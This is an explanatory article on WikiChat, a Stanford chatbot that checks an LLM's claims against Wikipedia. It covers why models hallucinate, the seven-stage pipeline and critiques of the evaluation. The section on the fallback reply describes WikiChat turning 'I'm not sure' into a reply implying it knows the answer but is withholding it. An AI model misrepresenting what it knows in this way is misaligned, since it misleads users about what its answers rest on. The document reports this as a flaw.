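# WikiChat: grounding a chatbot's answers in Wikipedia to reduce hallucination

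## The problem WikiChat was built to solve

WikiChat is a chatbot that researchers at Stanford University built in 2023 to talk about any subject without making facts up. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text and writes a reply by predicting what comes next. WikiChat checks what the model writes against the English Wikipedia instead of relying on the model's memory, and it also searches Wikipedia for further material. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that "almost never hallucinates". A hallucination here is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported.

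### Why a language model states false things fluently

A language model learns in training which sentences are likely. It gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns, and famous facts right because they recur often. But a person's birthday follows no pattern, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

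The same paper proves that such errors follow from pretraining, the stage in which a model fits itself to a large body of text. The proof compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The model faces an even mix of valid statements and random false ones, and a statement counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the share of false statements in what it writes unprompted. Then:

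err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays the term |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the total the training text gives them, and it is normally small after pretraining. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones at roughly twice its misclassification rate. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. These results assume error-free training text, which no real model has. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would fit its training text very poorly.

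Developers then train the model further on how to answer, and they could use this stage to teach it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 10% sure of a date therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their judgements rewards a model for sounding sure. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong" and did not double-check its work.

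Researchers disagree about how much hallucination can be removed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the argument about guessing and a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. It also cites contrary evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Because the proof covers all conceivable inputs, it doesn't establish how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask. WikiChat's designers didn't need to settle the disagreement, because their system looks statements up in Wikipedia instead of relying on the model's estimate of its own certainty.

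### Recent events and little-known subjects

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) traces the gaps in a model's knowledge to two main sources. Models fail to memorise facts that appear rarely in their training text, and they don't learn facts that are missing from it, including all events after the text was collected.

The second gap was wide in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, but the vast majority of its training text ended in September 2021, so the model had very little information about the eighteen months before its release. Models seldom decline to answer questions about events after their training text ends. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as often inventing facts or giving outdated ones, and mentions that Meta's LLaMA 2 tended to use information from years such as 2019, even though its training text extended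 into 2022.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models recall rare facts. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, for example both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and above 55% when there were ten thousand. The gap does not seem to arise because questions about obscure things are harder, since humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, though they had the relevant text in front of them. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions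 that had lost many documents, which suggests a causal link. They estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to answer the rare questions competitively from memory.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reaches a similar result with an easier measure of a subject's popularity, its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000 in total, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Greater size improved scores mainly on questions about popular subjects.

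The WikiChat team built its tests around these weak spots. The head topics are the most viewed Wikipedia articles, the tail topics are the least viewed, and the recent topics are the articles that editors changed most after the tested models' training data ended. In the first version of the paper, the examples were Albert Einstein and FC Barcelona for head topics, Thomas Percy Hilditch and the Finnish television series *Hell's Kitchen Suomi* for tail topics, and Prince Harry's memoir *Spare* for recent topics. The team argued that earlier evaluations with human judges had kept to familiar subjects, which made chatbots look better than they were. Its results support this, since the best version of WikiChat beat GPT-4 by 3.9 percentage points on head topics, but by 38.6 on tail topics and 51.0 on recent ones.

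### Two earlier remedies

Developers already had ways of grounding a chatbot, which means basing its answers on passages from a chosen body of text. The most common is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches the text and then gives the passages it finds to the LLM to answer from. This helps a lot with obscure subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool outscored an unaided GPT-3 on questions about the least popular subjects. On popular subjects, however, retrieval sometimes made large models worse, because a misleading passage led them to give a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a correct one.

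WikiChat's designers were concerned that when a search finds nothing useful, the LLM still has to reply, so it answers from memory. As evidence, Semnani and colleagues note that only 58.7% of the facts produced by Bing Chat, Microsoft's search-based chatbot, were grounded in what it had retrieved.

That number comes from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial systems in February and March 2023, and 34 human annotators judged whether the web pages cited in each sentence fully supported it. Bing Chat scored 58.7%, Perplexity 68.7%, NeevaAI 67.6% and YouChat 11.1%. The audit measured something slightly different from what the WikiChat paper takes the number to show. It scored whole sentences rather than single facts, so a sentence failed if one detail was unsupported. It also checked only cited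 pages, so a sentence failed if its support was on a page that Bing Chat had found but not cited. Liu and colleagues also warn that verifiability is not factuality. The other 41.3% of Bing Chat's sentences were not necessarily false, but a user could not fully confirm them from the cited pages.

The audit lends some support to the idea of gap-filling. Across the four systems, 63.4% of sentences were supported for Google queries that have a short answer on Wikipedia, compared with 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which usually have no ready answer online. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that systems write unsupported statements when the search finds no direct answer.

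A chatbot that only repeats passages from its sources can be accurate but unhelpful. Bing Chat's citations were the most accurate of the four, yet annotators found its answers the least useful. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it had found. These statements matched their sources but didn't answer the question.

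The second remedy reverses the order. The LLM answers first, from memory, and a checker then splits the reply into self-contained factual claims, looks for evidence on each, and removes or corrects those that fail. This deals with errors directly, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model never had. Suppose someone asks a model whose training ended in 2021 about the 2023 Australian Open. It may invent a winner, a score and a few remarks on the final. Once the checker removes these, the only claim left may be that the Australian Open is a tennis tournament held in Melbourne. In the WikiChat team's tests, about a third of the claims in the models' first replies failed the check, and the share was much higher on little-known and recent topics. Fact-checking alone therefore leaves a chatbot with the least to say on these topics, where users most need help.

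### Combining the two

WikiChat combines both remedies. It searches Wikipedia for the subject of the conversation and extracts the relevant facts. Separately, the LLM generates a reply without using the search results, and the system keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. WikiChat then writes the final answer from both sets of facts. The whole process has seven stages.

The search and the LLM make up for each other's weaknesses. If the search misses what the user wanted, the LLM's own reply may still contain it, and WikiChat checks each claim in that reply to keep out fabrications. The search can also supply information about recent events that the LLM lacks. When neither yields anything, WikiChat is meant to say that it does not know.

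The stages use few-shot prompts, which are instructions to a language model that include a few worked examples of the task. A developer can therefore switch to a different LLM without first collecting training data for it.

WikiChat relies on the English Wikipedia to check its claims. The team chose it, which they describe as the largest hand-curated body of free text. Its breadth suits a chatbot that must talk about anything, and its editors quickly add events that happen after a model's training ends. Wikipedia's verifiability policy also requires sources to support what its articles state, and WikiChat applies a similar rule to a chatbot's claims, using Wikipedia as the source.

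The team takes Wikipedia to be correct and defines factual accuracy as the percentage of a chatbot's claims that Wikipedia supports. A claim that repeats a mistake in an article therefore counts as accurate, and even a true claim does not count if no article supports it.

### The lab, the paper and the award

WikiChat comes from Stanford's Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL), which is led by the computer science professor Monica Lam. The lab builds assistants that connect LLMs to databases and other conventional software, in the belief that LLMs need support from more dependable systems. Lam compares an LLM by itself to the speech centres of the brain, which rely on other regions for attention and planning. Sina Semnani, the first author, wrote the paper with Violet Yao, Heidi Zhang and Lam.

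The first version of the WikiChat paper, posted in May 2023, used GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous generation of models, and compared WikiChat with GPT-3.5 alone and with Atlas, a research system that also uses retrieval. Jullien, Kolbe and Bayer (2023) reviewed it that July in *Wikipedia-grounded chatbot "outperforms all baselines" on factual accuracy*, published in a monthly newsletter on Wikipedia research. They called the results impressive but pointed out that the comparison left out the chatbots people were actually using, such as ChatGPT and Bing.

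A revision in October 2023 partly answered that objection. The team added a version of WikiChat built on GPT-4, compared it with GPT-4 alone, and ran a study with human users. They also added a distilled version by training LLaMA, a small model from Meta, to reproduce the outputs of a larger model. The revision still did not include Bing Chat. In the paper, "GPT-4" means the March 2023 model without web search, so its scores are of little use for judging later systems.

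The paper came out in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and Semnani presented it in Singapore. EMNLP introduced Findings in 2020 as a companion publication. Paper Digest's *EMNLP 2020 (Findings Track) Highlights* (2020) explains that Findings takes papers that the main conference does not accept but that the programme committee judges to have enough substance, quality and novelty to publish. WikiChat therefore passed peer review but was not selected for the main programme.

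In June 2024 the paper won the Research Award of the Year from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The Foundation set up the award in 2021 for recent research that could matter greatly to its projects. According to its *Awards Archive*, the judges chose two winners from almost 200 peer-reviewed publications from 2023. The Foundation praised WikiChat's technical results but said it gave the prize for "highlighting the importance of human-curated and managed high-quality content". It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its citation repeats the accuracy figures from the paper, so the award is better evidence of the paper's importance to Wikipedia than of those figures.

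WikiChat's central assumption is that Wikipedia is reliable. The other winning paper that year found that the English Wikipedia had become more reliable over time, partly because editors who supported fringe content lost disputes over the rules and left or were forced out.

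## How WikiChat produces an answer, stage by stage

WikiChat runs seven prompts to answer one message from a user. Stages 1 and 2 search Wikipedia, stages 3 to 5 have the language model answer from memory and then check what it wrote, and stages 6 and 7 turn the remaining facts into a reply. Lam and Semnani say in *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*, a lecture for Stanford students, that three people spent four months on the prompts. With no benchmark score to improve step by step, the three tried the system on difficult conversations, traced each error to its cause, and changed a stage or added an example to its prompt.

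This section follows one question from the team's tests. A user simulated by GPT-4 asked, "Can you tell me about the 2023 Australian Open Men's singles final?" WikiChat, running on GPT-4, replied that Novak Djokovic had beaten Stefanos Tsitsipas 6-3, 7-6, 7-6 for his tenth Australian Open title, and had equalled Rafael Nadal's record of 22 major titles. Semnani and colleagues print the question and the reply but not the steps between them, though most of these are easy to reconstruct from their prompts.

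### Searching Wikipedia

In stage 1, the model turns the conversation into a search query. The prompt has it imagine that it is chatting with a user and looking things up on Google. The model writes what it would type into the search box and chooses a date for the results, which can be "recent", a particular year or "none". For the tennis question, a sensible output would be "2023 Australian Open men's singles final" with the year 2023.

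The model writes a search query because the user's words often make a poor one. In one of the prompt's six worked examples, the conversation is about LeBron James and the user asks whether he played well in his last game. The query replaces "he" with the player's name and sets the date to "recent". The model also decides whether to search. It should search when the user asks a direct question such as "Who is Stephen Curry?", but also when the user makes a remark such as "I really like Stephen Curry", because a good reply to that needs facts too.

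The team asks for a date because existing systems handled time badly. *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a later lecture by Lam and Semnani in the same course, gives an example set in March 2023. A chatbot correctly tells the user that *House of the Dragon* won the Golden Globe for best drama series. Two sentences later it says the series "is expected to win" the award in January 2023, because one of the texts it retrieved dates from December 2022. Lam and Semnani say this happens because a language model learns from texts of all periods at once and has a poor sense of time passing. All seven prompts therefore include the current date.

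WikiChat sends the query to ColBERT, not Google. ColBERT is a search model that scores passages by how closely they match a question. The team had cut the English Wikipedia of 28 April 2023 into separate passages of at most 120 words. Each passage begins with its article's title, which counts towards the limit and identifies the subject even when the text says only "he" or "the film". The team left out tables and information boxes, so the 2023 system could not find facts that appeared only there. A later version by Semnani and colleagues searches them as well. WikiChat then reorders the top results to suit the date chosen in stage 1 and keeps three passages.

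Stage 2 reduces these passages to a list of relevant bullet points. The model receives each passage separately, along with the query, and writes out the relevant parts, or "None" if there are none. One of the seven worked examples pairs the query "age of Bruce Willis" with a passage about a different man, Matt Willis, that gives his age at four points in his life. A model could easily pick one of these ages by mistake.

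The filter guards against the gap-filling that worried WikiChat's designers. Lam and Semnani report that when their lab tried Bing Chat on questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, nine out of ten tests contained hallucinations, especially where the search had found nothing relevant. WikiChat therefore never gives the raw passages to the prompt that writes the reply. In the tennis example, the bullet points would include the players, the score and the records that Djokovic equalled or extended.

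### Checking what the model remembers

Stage 3 uses the simplest of the seven prompts. It has no worked examples and instructs the model to be friendly, knowledgeable and truthful and to answer in at most one paragraph. The prompt includes the conversation and the date but no search results, so WikiChat can run this stage at the same time as the search.

Semnani and colleagues include this step because a model can answer questions that no single passage answers. In their example, a user asks whether Apple will remain a big player in technology. GPT-4 replied that it would, citing Apple's record of innovation, loyal customers, strong finances and work on new technologies such as augmented reality. A search for the user's question might well miss some of these points, since they are probably in different articles.

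This stage almost certainly contributed nothing on the tennis question. The team also gave GPT-4 the same prompt and question without WikiChat. GPT-4, whose training text mostly ended in 2021, described an exciting match between "Player A" and "Player B", which Player A won.

Stage 4 splits the model's answer into claims that can be checked separately. An answer can be partly true and partly false, so a single verdict would either accept the false part or discard the true part. Each claim must make sense by itself, so the model replaces pronouns with names and relative dates with actual ones. In one example, a chatbot answers a question about this year's Chinese New Year with "It was on February 5th", and the model rewrites this as "Chinese New Year in 2022 was on February 5th". The holiday fell on 1 February that year, but this stage doesn't check whether claims are true. Each claim also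 gets a date label for the search that follows.

The prompt for stage 4 excludes opinions and subjective statements, which limits what the model's own answer can add. In the Apple example, Wikipedia can confirm the company's market value but not the judgement that Apple will stay ahead of its competitors. For the final reply to include such a judgement, the model has to form it again in stage 6 from the remaining facts.

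In stage 5, WikiChat searches Wikipedia again, once for each claim, and keeps two passages for each as evidence. The model reasons step by step about whether the passages support the claim, refute it or contain too little information, and it may choose "supports" only if they fully support the claim. WikiChat discards every claim not labeled "supports".

The first worked example in the prompt shows why checking a claim takes more than matching its words to a passage. A user who has just watched Mauna Loa, the Hawaiian volcano, erupt asks when the eruption started. The chatbot answers 25 March 1984, which stage 4 turns into the claim that Mauna Loa's last eruption started on that date. One of the two retrieved passages confirms that an eruption began on 25 March 1984, but the other describes one that began on 27 November 2022. The 1984 eruption was therefore not the last, and the model labels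 the claim as refuted.

WikiChat drops a claim that fails instead of correcting it. In the Mauna Loa example, the evidence contains the right date, 2022, but stage 5 passes on only the claims it accepts, not the evidence. The date would reach the user only if the search in stages 1 and 2 had also found it.

The team first considered a specialised model for this job, the Kernel Graph Attention Network (KGAT). Its developers had trained it on FEVER, a large set of claims for testing fact-checkers. Semnani and colleagues found that it did well on claims of that kind but poorly on chatbots' claims, though they give no scores for the comparison. People had made the FEVER claims by editing Wikipedia sentences, which left accidental patterns that a model can learn to rely on and that chatbots' claims lack. KGAT also takes only the claim and the evidence as input, whereas a prompt can include the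 conversation, which often clarifies what a claim refers to.

### Writing the reply

Stage 6 writes a draft of at most one paragraph from the bullet points and the accepted claims. The prompt combines them into a single list of search results, without marking which facts came from Wikipedia passages and which from the model's own memory. The draft doesn't have to use every fact. In one worked example, a parent who has already heard about the distant galaxies found by the James Webb Space Telescope asks what else to tell a nine-year-old. Two of the three facts in the list are about those galaxies, and the answer uses only the third, that the telescope is named after a former head of NASA.

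In stage 7 the model criticises the draft and revises it. It comments on four qualities and gives each a score out of 100:

- relevance, meaning that the reply addresses the question directly and leaves out side issues
- naturalness, meaning engaging language and a reasonable length
- non-repetitiveness
- temporal correctness, which includes using the past tense for events that are over.

The model then revises the draft based on its comments. In another example about *House of the Dragon*, the chatbot is asked why it likes the series. Its draft praises the plot and visuals but also guesses at the release date. The draft scores 60 out of 100 for relevance, and the revision removes the date.

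The team split the writing into two stages because the models struggled to meet all these criteria in one attempt. A single prompt illustrating them all would have needed more long sample conversations than the models could process at once. In ratings by GPT-4, the stage 7 revision raised the scores of the GPT-4 version of WikiChat by 0.2 points out of 5 for relevance and 0.3 for naturalness. On recent topics, the share of replies that handled time correctly rose by six percentage points.

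### How much material each route supplies

Semnani and colleagues counted what each of the two routes produced in an average turn of WikiChat on GPT-4. In the table below, the columns for items entering the draft and the model's share are calculated from their counts.

| Topics | Bullet points from search | Claims in the model's answer | Claims that pass the check | Items entering the draft | Share from the model | Claims in the final reply |
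|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.3 | 2.8 | 80.1% | 6.5 | 34% | 4.4 |
| Tail | 3.6 | 2.2 | 55.4% | 4.8 | 25% | 3.1 |
| Recent | 4.0 | 2.1 | 43.8% | 4.9 | 19% | 3.4 |
| All | 4.0 | 2.4 | 61.7% | 5.5 | 27% | 3.6 |

For all topics together, the calculation is:

2.4 × 0.617 ≈ 1.5 accepted claims

4.0 + 1.5 = 5.5 items

1.5 / 5.5 ≈ 27%

Semnani and colleagues also report 27%, but they describe it as the model's share of the claims "in the final response". By their own counts, it is the model's share of the material entering the draft. The same calculation reproduces their figures for the GPT-3.5 and LLaMA versions, 32.2% and 24.5%. The final reply contains only 3.6 claims on average, so stages 6 and 7 leave out or merge much of what they receive. The counts don't show whether these stages drop more of the model's claims or more of the bullet points, so the model's share of what users read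 could be higher or lower than 27%.

The model contributes most on popular subjects and least on recent ones, where more than half of its claims fail fact-checking. The search still yields about four bullet points per turn on recent subjects.

The counts also determine how often WikiChat has to call the model. Stages 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 take one call each, while stage 2 takes one per passage and stage 5 one per claim. Lam and Semnani express this as:

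calls per reply = 5 + n + c

Here n is the number of passages retrieved for the user's query, and c is the number of claims in the model's answer. With three passages and an average of 2.4 claims, WikiChat makes about ten calls per reply, compared with one for an ordinary chatbot.

### Where errors can still enter

WikiChat checks the model's intermediate answer, not the reply that the user reads. Stage 5 checks only the claims from stage 4, which supply about a quarter of the material for the draft. The rest comes from stage 2's bullet points, which no later stage compares with the passages they came from.

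The stage 2 prompt asks for verbatim extracts from Wikipedia, but its worked examples reword the text. In one, a passage about a 1934 earthquake becomes four new sentences, each with the earthquake's name added. This makes the bullet points easier to use. The team evidently regards the stage as safe because the model works directly from Wikipedia's text, but the model could still attach a detail to the wrong person or event when it rewords a passage.

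The check in stage 5 is fallible too. Lam and Semnani cite tests by other researchers in which the best automatic method for comparing a statement with a paragraph, a few-shot prompt for ChatGPT, reached an F1 score of 83.2%. F1 combines the share of accepted statements that the paragraph supports with the share of supported statements that the method accepts. They call this score "not so good" and used human judges for their own evaluation. If the check wrongly rejects a true claim, the user only loses some information, but a false claim that passes goes into the draft as an established fact. The result also depends on which two passages the search returns. If the search had found only the article on the 1984 eruption of Mauna Loa, the model would have had much less reason to reject the claim.

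Stages 6 and 7 can then introduce new mistakes. The prompt for stage 7 forbids new information, but no step enforces this. Stage 7 also changes the text most where reliable material is scarcest. Semnani and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between drafts and final replies with BLEU, a score on which 100 means identical texts. For WikiChat on GPT-4, the score was 84.1 on head topics and 66.0 on tail topics.

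WikiChat can also reply with true facts that don't answer the question. Later in the tennis conversation, the simulated user asked for memorable moments from the final. WikiChat offered Djokovic's return to the top of the world rankings, which was a consequence of the match and not a moment in it. The team counted no factual errors in this conversation, and each claim by itself may well be correct.

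These gaps seldom led to false statements in the team's tests, since human judges found that 97.3% of the claims in the final replies of WikiChat on GPT-4 were supported. A developer who needs a stronger guarantee could run stages 4 and 5 again on the finished text, though this would take more calls to the model. According to its release notes on SourceForge, WikiChat 2.1 instead adds citations within the reply, which help users check the claims themselves.

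### When WikiChat finds nothing

Sometimes the search yields no relevant bullet points and none of the model's claims passes the check. WikiChat then skips stage 6 and sends a fixed sentence, "Sorry, I'm not sure", to stage 7, which rewrites it to fit the conversation. Lam and Semnani call "I don't know" the hardest thing for a language model to say, so the team doesn't let the model decide when to say it. With GPT-4, WikiChat used this fallback in 12.7% of turns. The rate was 1.1% for head topics, 19.0% for tail topics and 18.0% for recent ones.

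The rewriting can remove WikiChat's admission that it doesn't know the answer. In Semnani and colleagues' example, a user asks whether the characters in the film *M3GAN* face any specific ethical dilemmas. WikiChat has found nothing on the subject, but it replies that the film does raise ethical questions about AI and that it doesn't want to spoil the plot by revealing them. The user would conclude that WikiChat knows the answer and is withholding it out of politeness. The reply also makes a claim about the film for which the system had no evidence at that point.

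The criteria in stage 7 probably encourage this, because the model must address the question directly and use engaging language, and a bare "I'm not sure" does neither very well. None of the four criteria covers whether the reply is honest about what WikiChat found, although the relevance criterion includes an instruction to acknowledge a partial or off-topic answer.

WikiChat gave a better reply in the team's user study, when a participant remarked that the new Indiana Jones film was said to have more of a political agenda than the earlier ones. It replied that it hadn't heard about that but that it was possible. This reply gave the user a correct idea of what information the system had, though the paper doesn't record whether it also began as the fixed sentence "Sorry, I'm not sure". A developer could get the same result more reliably by sending that sentence to the user unchanged, losing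 only some of the conversational tone that stage 7 adds.

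## How accurate WikiChat is, and how that was measured

The WikiChat team designed its own test because existing collections of sample conversations keep to familiar subjects and don't change, so the training data of newer models may cover everything in them. Fixed conversations also can't be used to compare two chatbots fairly, since the chatbots' conversations diverge after the first reply.

### The test

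Semnani and colleagues instead had GPT-4 play the user. They picked 60 Wikipedia articles as starting points, 20 each for head, tail and recent topics, and gave the simulated user the article's title and first sentence. Each chatbot had one conversation per article and replied five times in each, so it produced 300 replies.

The team then had GPT-4 split the replies into separate claims, 5,974 across all the systems. Crowdworkers judged the claims, because even GPT-4 was much worse than people at deciding whether a passage supports a claim. To qualify, workers had to score 90% on 22 test tasks. Three workers judged each claim after seeing the user's message, the chatbot's reply and five passages from Wikipedia, and the majority verdict counted. When the verdict was "not enough information", the team searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves. This kept a poor initial search from counting against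 a true claim, but it also meant that the team made the final decision on some of their own system's claims.

The simulated user sometimes gave the chatbot information that helped it answer. It was instructed not to volunteer information or correct mistakes, but in the conversation about the 2023 Australian Open it told GPT-4 who had played in the final and, later, the score. GPT-4 repeated both as facts. The first version of the paper noted the same problem with GPT-3.5. Such hints are most helpful to chatbots without search, such as GPT-4, so its score on recent topics is probably a little too high.

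### Accuracy by topic

The table shows each system's factual accuracy as a percentage. "GPT-4 alone" is the model without WikiChat, and Atlas is the older retrieval system, with 3 billion parameters. The means give each type of topic equal weight.

| System | Head | Tail | Recent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat on GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| WikiChat on GPT-3.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
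| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 |

These percentages, combined with the average number of claims per reply, give a rough count of errors. WikiChat on GPT-4 made about 1,090 claims, of which about 27 lacked support: about 5 on head topics, 17 on tail topics and 5 on recent ones. GPT-4 alone made about 760 claims, of which about 244 lacked support. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but with so few errors, the difference between 98.8% and 98.5% is not meaningful.

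The table also shows how much WikiChat's accuracy depends on the model that runs its stages. With GPT-3.5, WikiChat was less accurate than Atlas on both tail and recent topics, although both systems searched the same copy of Wikipedia.

### The study with human users

In June 2023 the team also had 40 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, chat about recent topics. WikiChat on GPT-4 reached 97.9% factual accuracy, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4 alone. These scores are close to those from the simulated conversations on recent topics, which is good evidence that the simulated user was a reasonable stand-in for real users.

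The paper's abstract describes this result as "55.0% better than GPT-4", which is a difference in percentage points (97.9 minus 42.9). WikiChat's accuracy was about 2.3 times GPT-4's, and 2.1% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 57.1% of GPT-4's.

The participants' ratings differed much less, at 3.8 out of 5 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4. One conversation suggests why. A participant asked GPT-4 about the 2023 HBO film *Reality*, and GPT-4 described a thriller set in a virtual reality game. The participant had thought the film was about a whistleblower, so GPT-4 added one to the game. It then invented a cast that included Tom Holland and Rami Malek. The participant said they loved both actors and asked what else Malek had been in recently. People who ask about a subject they don't know will have trouble noticing false answers, so user ratings are a poor substitute for checking claims.

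### Conversation quality

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that true claims raise accuracy scores of this kind even when the claims are irrelevant. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from long answers, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for other factual requests.

The WikiChat team therefore scored conversation quality separately, using GPT-4 as the judge. The first three columns of the table below give average scores out of 5, as Lam and Semnani present them. The other columns show how well the judges agreed on a sample of 50 replies, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

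| Criterion | WikiChat on GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Atlas | GPT-4 and author 1 | GPT-4 and author 2 | The two authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Informational | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Natural | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Non-repetitive | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Temporally correct | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 | not given | not given | not given |

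Agreement was weakest on naturalness, where GPT-4 barely agreed with one author and the two authors did not agree much with each other. GPT-4 was also grading its own replies and those of a system built on it. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between WikiChat and GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other. The informational score is also biased, because the first version of the paper defines it as a decent amount of information, "factually accurate or not", so a chatbot can get full marks for an invented answer and lose marks for saying "I don't know".

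Atlas's low scores are more convincing, because the gaps are large and its conversations support them. When the simulated user asked how the tennis final went, Atlas replied only that it was a three-set match. When asked for the score of each set, it gave the match score as the score of the first set. The WikiChat team counted no factual errors in this conversation, so garbled or unhelpful answers don't always lower the accuracy score.

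### How much of the lead comes from having Wikipedia

Much of WikiChat's 51-point lead on recent topics comes from GPT-4's lack of a search tool, so the lead doesn't show how much WikiChat's seven stages help. A fairer comparison would have been with GPT-4 using ordinary retrieval to answer directly from the same Wikipedia passages, but the team did not test this.

Atlas's results give a rough idea of how much retrieval helps without WikiChat's checks. Atlas beat GPT-4 by 41.9 points on recent topics and 30.5 on tail topics, around four fifths of WikiChat's lead. Its task was easier in one respect, because it made only 1.4 claims per reply, against WikiChat's 3.6, and often copied them from the passages it found. Even so, most of WikiChat's advantage on these topics probably comes from consulting Wikipedia at all. The remaining 8 or 9 points could come from the fact-checking, from the filtering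 of search results, or from GPT-4 being far more capable than the model inside Atlas.

The paper's two versions provide further evidence. In the first, Atlas used the newest Wikipedia index its developers supplied and scored 64.7% on recent topics. For the revision, the team gave it the same Wikipedia copy as WikiChat "for a fair comparison", and it scored 89.4%. Its score on head topics rose by only about three points. The average lead of WikiChat on GPT-3.5 over Atlas fell from 11.0 points to 0.4. The index may not account for all of these changes, because the team also ran new conversations for the revision.

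Tilman Bayer, who wrote the part about WikiChat in the review by Jullien and colleagues, had already criticized the choice of systems to compare it with. The original comparison included GPT-3.5 but not ChatGPT, and Bayer did not regard the two as equivalent, since ChatGPT had received extensive further training from humans. The revision responded by adding GPT-4, a stronger model, but it still did not compare WikiChat with another system that combined a leading language model with search.

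The October 2023 paper also does not measure how much each stage adds to accuracy, which would require running WikiChat with one stage removed at a time. The first version did estimate that WikiChat would take in 16% more inaccurate facts without fact-checking. That number seems to come from the count of rejected claims:

2.5 claims × 26% rejected = 0.65 rejected claims per reply

2.2 bullet points + 1.85 accepted claims = 4.05 items

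0.65 / 4.05 ≈ 16%

This calculation treats every rejected claim as false, and many of them were probably true.

### True claims that WikiChat discards

On head topics, WikiChat's check accepted 80.1% of the claims in GPT-4's intermediate answers. When GPT-4 answered alone, using the same prompt, human judges found that Wikipedia supported 94.9% of its claims on these topics. If the intermediate answers were equally accurate, the check must have discarded at least the difference:

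94.9 − 80.1 = 14.8 percentage points

14.8 / 94.9 ≈ 16% of the supported claims

This is a minimum, because for every false claim the check let through, it must have rejected one more true claim. It is also only an estimate, since the two sets of conversations differ. On tail topics the two percentages are almost equal, 55.4 and 56.0, but the check may not work better there, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims could cancel out.

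Automatic fact-checkers often reject true claims. Amatya and colleagues tested one that compares claims with web search results. Among claims on which two human judges agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Such a checker can't distinguish a false claim from a true one for which the search finds no evidence.

Factual accuracy does not reflect these losses, because it covers only the claims a chatbot makes. About one in eight of WikiChat's replies say "I'm not sure", and these do not lower its score because they contain no claims to mark wrong. WikiChat achieved its accuracy while making more claims per reply than GPT-4, with an average of 4.4 against 2.8 on head topics. It also made more claims on tail and recent topics. The bullet points from the search added more claims than the check removed. Users lose most when the check discards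 the actual answer and the search has not found it either.

### Wikipedia as the standard of truth

The test checks claims against Wikipedia, the same source WikiChat answers from, which favours WikiChat over GPT-4. In an example from the first version of the paper, the claim "Priyank Kharge is an avid reader" fails because Wikipedia doesn't mention the Indian politician's hobbies. GPT-4 learned from much more than Wikipedia, so some of its claims on tail topics may have failed because Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

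Amatya and colleagues checked a set of claims from biographies twice, first with web search and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, and accuracy scores fell by about twenty points. The WikiChat team reduced the risk of missing support for a claim by searching all of Wikipedia by hand, not just one article. Still, GPT-4's score of 56.0% on tail topics is better read as the share of its claims that Wikipedia confirmed than as the share that were true.

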